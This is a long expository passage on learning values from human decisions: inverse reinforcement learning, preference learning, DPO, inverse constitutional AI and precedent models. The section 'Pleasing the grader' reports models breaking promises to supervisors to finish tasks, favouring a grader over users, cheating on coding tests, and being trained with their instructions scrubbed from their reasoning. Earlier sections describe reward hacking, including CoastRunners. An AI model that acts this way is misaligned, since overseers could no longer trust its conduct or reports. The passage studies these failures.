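A single reward function doesn't show which values lie behind it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into two tasks. The machine first learns what each value means in a particular setting (*grounding*), then how much weight each person gives to each value (that person's *value system*).

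They illustrate the idea with two driving routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway even though it is less efficient. Somebody who saw only this trip could easily conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability.

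Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding from comparisons showing how much better one course of action serves a value than another. They learn the weights with a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts with an initial set of weights, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each situation, and adjusts the weights.

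They tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (putting saving lives above almost everything else). In the other, drivers choose routes through a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The grounding took 10,000 comparisons for each value in the first simulation and 7,000 in the second. The learned meanings correctly ranked pairs of random courses of action more than 98 percent of the time for the firefighters and every time for the drivers. The table shows some of the results for the weights.

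| Simulated agent | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs of courses ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Driver (same values) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Driver (same values) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

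The driver in the last row gives no weight to sustainability, but the method infers a weight of about 0.15. The learned weights still reproduce that driver's routes exactly, apart from ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also save fuel in this network, so the most efficient route is usually also the most sustainable, and weight on one value can substitute for weight on the other. The error is harmless while the two values favor the same routes. But if electric cars broke the link between speed and fuel use, a machine with the learned weights might send this driver on slower, greener routes that the driver has no reason to want.

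The method works well when its assumptions hold, but the experiments give little evidence about how it performs when they don't. The simulated agents all shared one understanding of each value, combined their values by addition and chose based on the result. The researchers also calculated the weights from the agents' complete policies instead of a limited sample of their choices. They acknowledge that they have not yet tried the method on real sequences of human decisions.

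For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded people from different cultural groups playing a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which players have to decide quickly whether to help each other. A University of Washington article, which shares the title *Can Machines Learn Morality?* with the Delphi paper, describes four training sets. Two contained altruistic and non-altruistic play, and two contained play by Latino and by white, non-Latino Americans. Agents trained on the Latino players' data were more altruistic than those trained on the white players' data.

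Another test put the agents in a different situation, where they could donate some of their money to someone in need. According to the University of Washington (2025), the agents trained on the Latino players' data again gave more. An agent that only copied people's moves in a kitchen would have no basis for deciding whether to donate, so this is a real, if small, example of a learned reward function working in a new situation. But helping a fellow cook and giving money are both plainly altruistic, and somebody has to specify which feature of the new situation counts as helping. The researchers want tests with more groups, competing values and harder problems.

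### Everything people care about

The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a much larger version of the project. In *ambitious value learning*, as the essay defines it, a machine works out from people's behaviour a single utility function covering everything that matters to them, and an AI system then pursues it more capably than people could. The proposal is only about how to define the behaviour we want from an AI system, so it assumes unlimited computing power and data. The data can include how people would act in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there.

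The essay's author nevertheless expects to argue that the project is difficult and probably the wrong goal. To do better than people, a machine needs a model of their mistakes, which it can't get from their behaviour. In the comments, one reader proposes starting with what people say about how they want their lives to go. The author replies that this assumes such statements contain no mistakes, an assumption that is better than most but still false. People who had lived through different experiences might also have different values, and then it is unclear whose utility function the machine should learn.

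*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects instead that human values are hierarchical and that a single scale of reward flattens the hierarchy. A committee member may care about hardship because debt can cost people their homes, and about punctuality only because the office needs the money. A pair of weights records how much each consideration counted but not why, so a machine couldn't infer from them that punctuality should stop mattering if the office no longer needed the money.

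A machine has far less to learn from a fee committee's file, because it only needs to learn the aims of the office and not everything its members care about. This makes the learning problem easier, as long as people use the resulting reward function only to run the fee office.

### Using a reward function without maximizing it

For a single yes-or-no decision, inferring a reward function has little advantage over copying the decisions. The formula with two weights is logistic regression, which a developer could also use for behaviour cloning. A reward function is more useful in longer tasks, such as the dispute between neighbours in which an AI mediator has made a careless promise. If a machine had a reward function that represented what mediators were trying to achieve, and could predict how the neighbours would react, it could compare the ways of dealing with the promise.

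Inverse reinforcement learning loses the safety argument for imitation, which doesn't cover a machine that searches for the highest score. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because crashing round in circles scored more points. People wrote that reward function by hand, but a learned one can fail in the same way. The committee's reward function gives 2.2 points for each waiver granted to a person in hardship with no earlier lateness. A machine that also controlled billing could collect more points by charging such people late fees they didn't owe and then waiving them.

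A developer can avoid this by using the reward function only to predict. The machine then puts the weights back into the choice formula, with the same β, and reproduces the committee's grant rates. Even the self-defeating reading does no damage, because its two errors cancel out. But the machine is again no better than the committee. The office could get some of the benefit with less of the danger by letting the machine use the reward function to suggest options missing from the file, such as a payment plan, for the committee to accept or reject.

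## How learning from preferences differs

*Preference learning* trains a system on people's comparisons between options instead of on old rulings. For example, a committee member might say that a payment plan suggested by a machine would be better than a waiver, and a developer could train a system on thousands of such answers. This method suits tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't produce one themselves. Few people could steer a simulated hopping robot through a backflip, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught one to do backflips using 900 judgments of which of two short video clips looked more like a backflip. The judgments took less than an hour of human time.

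### From picks to a policy

With a language model, the usual procedure starts with two responses to the same request. A person picks the better one. The developer then trains a *reward model*, which gives each response *y* to a request *x* a score r(x, y). The *Bradley-Terry model* connects scores to picks:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))).

If raters prefer draft A to draft B 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so A's score is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is the log loss applied to the raters' choices. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to both drafts' scores would leave the predictions unchanged.

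Next, the developer trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy close to the model it started from, π<sub>ref</sub>, developers subtract a penalty from the average score. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π<sub>ref</sub>. The best policy under this penalty is

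π(y | x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either draft. With λ = 1, the trained policy writes A 80 percent of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With λ = 0.1, the odds of A rise to 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million to one, so the policy almost always writes A even though raters prefer it only moderately. The starting model also affects the result. If it wrote A one time in ten, the policy trained with λ = 1 would write A 31 percent of the time.

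Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for the best policy so that the policy's own probabilities express the score. A developer can then fit the policy directly to the picks. For a chosen response y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response y<sub>l</sub>, the loss is

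−log σ( λ log [π(y<sub>w</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x)] − λ log [π(y<sub>l</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls when the probability of the chosen response, relative to the starting model, grows by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong have the most influence on training. Because only the gap between the two factors matters, the loss can also fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. On summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method (DPO for short) did at least as well as reinforcement learning.

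### The options people chose from

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons and demonstrations as the same kind of evidence. In both, a person picks an option *c* from a set *C*, with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in *C*, and β is again the person's reliability. If *C* contains just two drafts and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If *C* contains every course of action open to the person, it is the formula behind maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The assumption about how people choose is therefore the same in both cases, and the difference lies in what the learner knows about *C*.

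A rater chooses between two options shown on a screen, but for a recorded decision the learner usually has to guess what else the decider could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. For example, the fee file contains 58 waivers. If members could have offered payment plans instead and never did, they presumably think plans are much worse, because if they liked both equally, the chance of 58 waivers and no plans would be 1 in 2<sup>58</sup>. If the office didn't allow plans, the 58 waivers are no evidence of what members think of them. A learner that wrongly assumed plans were available would never propose one, while a learner that wrongly assumed they were unavailable might keep proposing them after members had already rejected them dozens of times.

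Curators can reduce this problem by recording which options were open. Some records include this by design. In final-offer arbitration, for example, the arbitrator must pick one party's last offer unchanged, so each award is a comparison between two known options. If the fee committee's members could only grant or refuse, each ruling likewise compares those two options for one applicant, and the two kinds of data have the same mathematical form.

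A demonstration can still give a learner more information than a comparison, because it is evidence against every other option the person could have chosen. In small simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot selected whichever kind of feedback was expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best early, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for refining the estimate. An office could follow the same order by training on the file first and then asking members to compare options in cases the file leaves unclear.

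### Who answers, and which questions they get

The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds per comparison on average, which is long enough to see whether a robot has fallen over but not to read a construction dispute. Raters also usually have nothing at stake, whereas a committee that grants too many waivers may run short of money, and one that refuses too many may face complaints. But real consequences can also distort decisions, because a member who fears complaints may grant a waiver to whoever seems most likely to complain.

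Demonstrations don't always have higher quality and less noise than comparisons, though *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) says they do. New York's bail judges made consequential decisions, yet their departures from the usual pattern seem to have been mostly noise.

Comparisons are noisy too. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people slip even when one clip is obviously better. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied a small reward model trained on other data and then on 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers. The extra training raised its agreement with the human picks from 57 to 74 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, sided with the human pick in 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model agreed with that pick both before and after the extra training,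 but in only 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be bad human picks, although two language models can also share a mistaken idea of what is helpful.

A clearer advantage of comparisons is that they let a developer choose what to ask. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this crude method did worse than choosing pairs at random. Asking throughout training mattered more. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The early clips hadn't shown raters what a more skilled agent would do.

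Many preference datasets share this weakness with closed archives of rulings, because developers often download a public collection of comparisons and never speak to the raters. A developer training a system to copy a sitting committee's decisions can also use DAgger to ask for new rulings. The advantage comes from being able to ask people more questions, whether they answer with rulings or comparisons.

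### A test with 550 questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared how preference learning and fine-tuning on examples change the stances that language models take. They started with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models of 4 and 8 billion. They tested the models on 550 questions adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Answering "no" to a question about stopping immigration, for instance, counted as support for immigration. The researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand.

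They first fine-tuned each model on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real people's conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older language model generated. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15.

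These changes broadly match the slant of the examples. Among the conversations most similar to the test questions, 63 percent in WildChat were neutral, while 62 percent in Alpaca were supportive. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer who picks examples only for their usefulness may also be choosing a model's stances.

The researchers then applied three preference methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that needs no reference model and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a set margin. After training on two standard datasets of about 61,000 comparisons each, the models mostly kept their stances from fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually take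 similar stances and often differ only in style or tone, so the choices carry little information about values.

Their description of the change as minimal does not fit some topics. On climate change, PPO raised the supportive share by 20 points and SimPO by 27, which is more than Alpaca changed the small Llama model's support for immigration.

To widen the gap, the researchers had another language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supportive answers marked as chosen and others with the labels reversed. The table shows the change in the supportive share on immigration, apparently for the same small Llama model in both columns.

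| Method | Standard comparisons | Wider gap, supportive answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 points | 0 points |
| DPO | +2 points | +53 points |
| SimPO | +18 points | +15 points |

Only DPO's effect on support grew. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model towards opposing immigration, but opposition didn't become its main stance. PPO hardly changed anything in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. They suspected that SimPO's margin explained its modest effect, but varying the margin made little difference. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, may also explain why DPO had more effect, since it was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. So a clear contrast between answers can change a model's stances a great deal under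 DPO, but the experiment doesn't show that the contrast is enough under other methods, or how much of the difference between methods comes from the training settings.

This is the closest test of the two kinds of training, but neither fine-tuning dataset consisted of decisions by a human decision-making body. Fine-tuning also always came first, so the experiment can't show which kind of data would have more influence from the same starting point. Stances are also a crude measure of values, because someone who opposes immigration to protect wages gets the same label as someone who opposes it on cultural grounds. Still, the results suggest that a model fine-tuned on a committee's rulings would keep most of the stances it learned from them, even after a later round of ordinary preference training. A round of DPO on comparisons that repeatedly contradicted the rulings could change those stances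 considerably.

### Getting a reward from examples

Because examples have so much influence, some researchers have tried to extract more from them than a model learns by copying them. Sun and van der Schaar note that many organizations already have good examples, such as doctors' prescriptions or conversations between customers and expert support staff. Comparisons cost extra, and collecting them can mean showing private data to outside raters. They also show that supervised fine-tuning tends to spread a model's probability over everything the examples contain. A developer can instead concentrate the model on the most typical responses by training a second model to distinguish recorded responses from the first model's, then rewarding the first model for responses that the second classifies as recorded.

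*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses the model's own answers, in place of the rejected options missing from a record. It alternates between adjusting a reward model to score the recorded answer above one the model has just generated, and updating the model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model's answers become indistinguishable from the recorded ones, the adjustments to the reward model cancel out on average.

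Li and colleagues tested the idea by training models on a set of comparisons with every rejected answer removed. On new pairs, ordinary fine-tuning gave the rejected answers more probability than the preferred ones, while both versions of their method ranked the preferred answers higher. The average score on a public leaderboard of general ability rose from 59.47 to 61.03 percent, a modest gain that provides little evidence about values.

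The weakness of this method is that it treats the policy's answers as rejected when nobody rejected them. If the policy proposed a payment plan to someone who had received a waiver, training would lower the plan's score, even if the committee had never considered payment plans and would have liked them. The method in effect assumes that the committee had the policy's answer as an option, which is a bad assumption whenever that answer is better than the recorded decision.

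A reward that people can read would make such errors easier to notice. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* by Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) describes a reward learned from examples alone and based on a small set of features of each response. The reward improved models whether or not they had already been fine-tuned, and it let a single policy adapt its responses to different audiences. Members of a fee office could read such a list of features and object if, say, an applicant's letter earned points for its length.

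### Pleasing the grader

Training a policy to get high scores may teach it to aim for whatever it has learned that the grader, the process that gives the scores, rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what they want.

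To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted. They never showed a model acting on either, so neither copy could imitate behaviour it had read about.

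The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a coding task that they could complete only by using it. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24 percent after reading that it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The late version's rate was already close to 87 percent before it read any documents, so reading that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior much more than reading that it rewarded finishing tasks.

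Other experiments used harmless style questions, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of the o3 run, models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of these other sources against each other, so the later models probably hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase in following the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Training that rewards cheating also seems to make reward-seeking worse. The grader's influence on one style choice averaged 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests through reinforcement learning.

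The evidence that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning comes from a single run, mostly on short coding problems. Reinforcement learning from people's preferences has the same basic structure, with a reward model as the grader, so the same concern applies, but these experiments didn't test it. They also didn't test DPO, which has no separate grader scoring the policy's answers during training.

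Copying a record removes this incentive. Training compares the model's output with what the committee decided, so guessing what a grader wants helps only if it also helps predict the decision. But a model can still learn to please a grader from examples. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please its grader, using supervised fine-tuning alone. They instructed the model to serve the grader, kept the runs in which it did, removed any mention of the instruction from its reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on these edited runs. When the grader and users wanted different styles in short programs, the grader's influence was 81 percentage points.

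A record of human decisions could contain a similar lesson. If managers check only refusals, a clerk who wants to avoid trouble may grant doubtful requests, and a copy would learn to grant them too. The starting model may already favour its grader, as the unmodified gpt-oss-120b did, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand rulings about late fees might not change how it behaves elsewhere. The protection ends if a developer later trains the copy towards a score, including one learned from the same rulings by inverse reinforcement learning.

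| Method | Data needed | What the machine learns | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Cases with the decisions people made | A policy that reproduces the decisions | It copies the deciders' mistakes and relies on cues that only accompany the decisions |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The same cases, plus assumptions about how people choose and what options they had | A reward function that would explain the decisions | Many different reward functions explain the same decisions |
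| Preference learning | People's picks between options they were shown | Scores that rank responses, or a policy fitted to the picks | The policy gets high scores without doing what people want |

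## Turning decisions into principles and binding precedents

A trained model usually stores what it has learned as numbers, so nobody at the fee office could inspect it to see what the old rulings commit the office to. Some researchers make those commitments explicit by searching the cases for a general principle. Others keep the cases as precedents and define exactly which later decisions would contradict them.

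### A rule that covers the ethicists' cases

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that works out a principle in dialogue with ethicists. They think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree, so the program learns only from cases the ethicists consider settled.

One of its subjects is when a car should take control from its driver. The ethicists name the duties involved, such as staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and give each option a whole number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. For example, if a driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road, taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. The ethicists prefer taking control, so the program stores the differences, +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy, as a positive example. Reversing the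 signs gives a negative example, which the principle must reject.

The program then uses *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rule it learns is a list of alternative clauses, each of which sets a minimum for one or more of the differences. At first the minimums are so low that every comparison passes. The program raises them until no negative example passes, and if this also excludes a positive example, it adds a clause that accepts that example.

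After six driving cases, the rule has five clauses. One option is preferable to the other if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is at least 1 point better at staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better at preventing collisions.
- It is at least 1 point better at preventing harm to people.
- It is at least 1 point better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
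- It is at most 1 point worse on each of four duties: staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

Anderson and Anderson use clauses because they had already proved that a weighted sum can't capture how duties interact. Each clause can also be traced to the cases that produced it, so a driver who asks why the car took over can get a specific answer.

The rule fits all six cases but fails on an obvious seventh. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, the rule ranks swerving above staying because swerving better prevents harm, but it also ranks staying above swerving because staying keeps the car in its lane. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule, but someone still has to think of cases like this one.

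They tested the program on 28 dilemmas about driving, medication reminders, search and rescue, and patients who refuse treatment. Five ethicists answered the same questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 percent) matched the program's. That figure overstates the program's performance, because 60 percent of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. More encouragingly, on every dilemma, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

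The program also reports a contradiction when two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts. The ethicists then have to name a feature they had left out or score the existing ones on a finer scale. For the 20 fee requests that combine hardship with earlier lateness, the committee would have to identify what made the ten granted ones different.

### Principles written by a language model

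Because experts can't score every case in a large record, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) use a language model instead in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In ordinary *constitutional AI*, a language model judges responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train on those judgments. The inverse method starts with recorded choices between pairs of responses and looks for a short list of principles that helps a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic explains why it wants certain behaviour rather than deriving principles from cases.

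The algorithm first shows the language model a pair of responses and the recorded choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups near-duplicates and keeps one principle from each group. The language model then applies each principle to the recorded pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm drops principles that don't help reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

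Their most informative test used AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between chatbot answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o already matched most of these choices, so a constitution could improve the results only slightly. The researchers therefore reversed every choice. GPT-4o matched 27 percent of the reversed choices without a constitution, and 66 percent of new ones with a constitution derived from just 65 comparisons. The method can therefore extract standards that contradict the model's default choices, though the constitution still failed to reproduce about a third of the human choices after reversal. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

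A curator could also use the method to look for biases. The principle "select the response that provides a numbered list format" applied to only 12 percent of the AlpacaEval comparisons, but it predicted 73 percent of those correctly. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices, so this doesn't show that the raters were thinking about lists. They also note that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, as four different rules did in the fee file.

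A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. Suppose the fee office's list has two entries, "favour people in hardship" and "be strict with people who have paid late before". If both apply to someone, the decision depends on who is using the list. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared two methods. One gave a language model the whole list and let it decide, and the other counted the votes of the separate principles. Across three datasets and six sets of models, the two methods agreed on only 73 percent of new comparisons. The language model matched the human choice 64.5 percent of the time, and the vote count did so 60.7 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50.

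Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73 percent of the time, while one model asked repeatedly agreed with itself 81 percent of the time. Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and had a model rewrite doubtful ones using examples of where those principles had succeeded and failed. This raised agreement between the two procedures to 78 percent, and counting votes became almost as accurate as letting a language model decide (64.6 against 65.5 percent). The small difference in accuracy is a good reason to count votes, because anyone can check the count. But the rewriting hardly reduced the disagreement between models about what a principle means, so an office that replaces its model may change its norms without editing its list of principles.

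People can also write some of the principles themselves. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) takes half of each constitution from recorded choices and half from constitutions that stakeholders wrote. The stakeholders' principles can include considerations that no recorded choice reflects, but they can't be scored by how well they predict choices.

### What one ruling commits a committee to

The philosopher John Horty's *reason model* keeps the cases and defines what they require. Horty developed it with Trevor Bench-Capon, a specialist in AI and law, to describe how precedent constrains common law courts. A precedent in this model consists of the facts, the outcome and the reason for the outcome. Each relevant fact, called a *factor*, favours one side. The reason is a set of factors on the winning side that the decider considered sufficient. The ruling establishes that this reason outweighs all the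 losing side's factors in the case.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, states this formally. Suppose a decider faces facts *X* and rules for one side because of reason *R*. Let *V* be any set of factors favouring the winner and *U* any set favouring the loser. The ruling ranks *V* above *U* if

R ⊆ V and U ⊆ X,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If the record is consistent, a later decision is allowed only if it doesn't reverse any of these rankings.

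Suppose the fee committee's first ruling concerns an applicant who is in hardship, has paid late before and gave no notice that this payment would be late. Hardship favours the applicant, and the other two factors favour the office. The next applicant is also in hardship and gave no notice, but has never paid late before.

| First ruling (invented example) | What the ruling establishes | The next applicant |
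|---|---|---|
| Granted because of hardship | Hardship outweighs earlier lateness and lack of notice, even combined | Must get the waiver |
| Refused because of no notice | Lack of notice outweighs hardship | Must be refused |
| Refused because of earlier lateness | Earlier lateness outweighs hardship | Either decision is allowed |
| Refused because of both | Earlier lateness and lack of notice together outweigh hardship | Either decision is allowed |

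If the committee granted the first request because of hardship, refusing the next applicant would mean giving lack of notice more weight than hardship, which would reverse the committee's earlier ranking. If it refused the first request because of the missing notice, granting the next one would also reverse its earlier ranking.

Three of the four rows are labelled "deny", yet they commit the committee to different things. When a record contains no reasons, Horty's *result model* treats all the winner's factors together as the reason (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022, *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*). An unexplained refusal therefore has the same effect as a refusal for both reasons and doesn't settle the next case.

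Precedents of this kind leave room for new considerations. After granting the first request because of hardship, the committee could still refuse someone with the same three factors who had already received a waiver that year. But its reason would have to include the earlier waiver, since it has already decided that the other two factors aren't enough.

Developers could also use the model to check a trained classifier. Liu and colleagues prove that a record without reasons is consistent exactly when some classifier could reproduce all its rulings and never change an outcome when factors in the winner's favour are added or factors against the winner are removed. For example, developers could test a model of the fee committee by taking requests that it grants, adding hardship to those that lack it, and looking for any that it now refuses.

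### Norms that grow case by case

In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed building a machine's norms piece by piece from decisions of this kind. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) describe such hybrid systems as an attempt to combine the clarity of handwritten norms with the convenience of norms learned from data. With precedents, people decide only the cases that come up, and each ruling has a definite meaning.

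In a talk called *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) suggested a robot childminder as one application. A parent might rule that the robot should stop a game because a child is frightened, although the other children are enjoying it. The robot could apply that ruling to later games in which the same reason holds and nothing new counts against stopping, and ask the parents about other cases. Several people could contribute rulings, and none of them would need to write a complete code of conduct. Horty co-leads a project, funded by the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. The project also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

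A drawback of building norms this way is that the order of the cases can change the result, even if the deciders' opinions stay the same. Suppose the committee would grant a waiver to somebody in hardship who gave no notice. It would refuse somebody in the same position who had also paid late before, citing the missing notice.

If the simpler request arrives first, the members grant it and so rank hardship above lack of notice. They can still refuse the other request, as long as their reason includes the earlier lateness. If the request with all three factors arrives first, they refuse it because of the lack of notice. They must then refuse the simpler request too, although they would have granted it if it had come first. The same members, with the same opinions, end up with opposite norms about lack of notice.

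The order of rulings matters while the committee is still deciding, because each ruling limits the next, but not after a file is closed, when the rankings from all its rulings are combined. The office could reduce the effect of order by asking members to decide a varied batch of requests provisionally, including variants with one fact changed, and to compare their reasons before any ruling becomes binding.

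### When precedents conflict

The original reason model assumes that the record is consistent, but the fee file isn't. In the 20 requests that combined hardship with earlier lateness, the ten grants imply that hardship outweighs lateness, and the ten refusals imply the reverse. The original rule allows only decisions that leave the record consistent. No new decision could do that here, so the rule would forbid every possible decision.

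Canavotto studies a repair Horty suggested, which requires only that a new decision add no conflict that the record doesn't already contain. Under this rule, at least one decision is always permitted, and the precedents never require both outcomes at once. Canavotto also proves that it is enough to compare the new decision with the existing rulings, instead of checking every pair of opposing reasons. With ten factors on each side, there are about a million such pairs, but a file of 100 rulings takes at most 200 comparisons.

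In practice, the rule forbids a decision only if some precedent contradicts it and none supports it. A supporting precedent must have the same outcome as the new decision and a reason that is part of the new decision's reason, and its winner must have overcome every opposing factor present in the new case. Canavotto illustrates this with people who have moved abroad and want to change where they pay income tax. Mr A had a permanent job abroad but had spent only one month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B also had a permanent job abroad and a short stay, as well as a foreign bank account, and she won because of her job. Mr C has a permanent job abroad, a short stay and a house in his home country. Mr A's case contradicts a decision in Mr C's favour, and Mrs B's case doesn't support one, because she had no house at home counting against her. Mr C must therefore lose, although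 the two precedents conflict.

If the only precedents are the 20 split fee rulings, the committee may decide either way on another applicant with both hardship and earlier lateness. For such cases, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that fewer precedents contradict, provided at least as many support it. That doesn't help here, because each decision has ten precedents for it and ten against. But if the applicant also gave no notice, the committee must refuse. The ten refusals contradict a grant, and the ten grants don't support it, because those applicants had all given notice.

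A contradictory record can still settle new cases, which is an advantage. But the number of past rulings on each side doesn't affect what is permitted, and this makes the rule fragile. Suppose the committee had granted 19 of the 20 requests and refused one through carelessness. It would still have to refuse the applicant who gave no notice, because granting that request would contradict the one refusal, and the 19 grants don't support granting it. One careless ruling out of 20 changes the grant rate predicted by behaviour cloning by five percentage points, but under the precedent rule it can decide the outcome for everyone who has one more factor against them. A curator who plans to treat a file as binding should therefore check isolated rulings with particular care.

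### Courts, dates and overruling

Legal systems can also resolve conflicts by looking at who made each decision and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) model this for common law courts in *When Precedents Clash*. A court should follow the most recent binding precedent from the highest court. A precedent no longer binds if a court with the power to overrule it has done so. It may also lose its force if it was *per incuriam*, meaning it was decided in ignorance of a binding precedent. A court may disregard its own mistakes of this kind but not those of a higher court.

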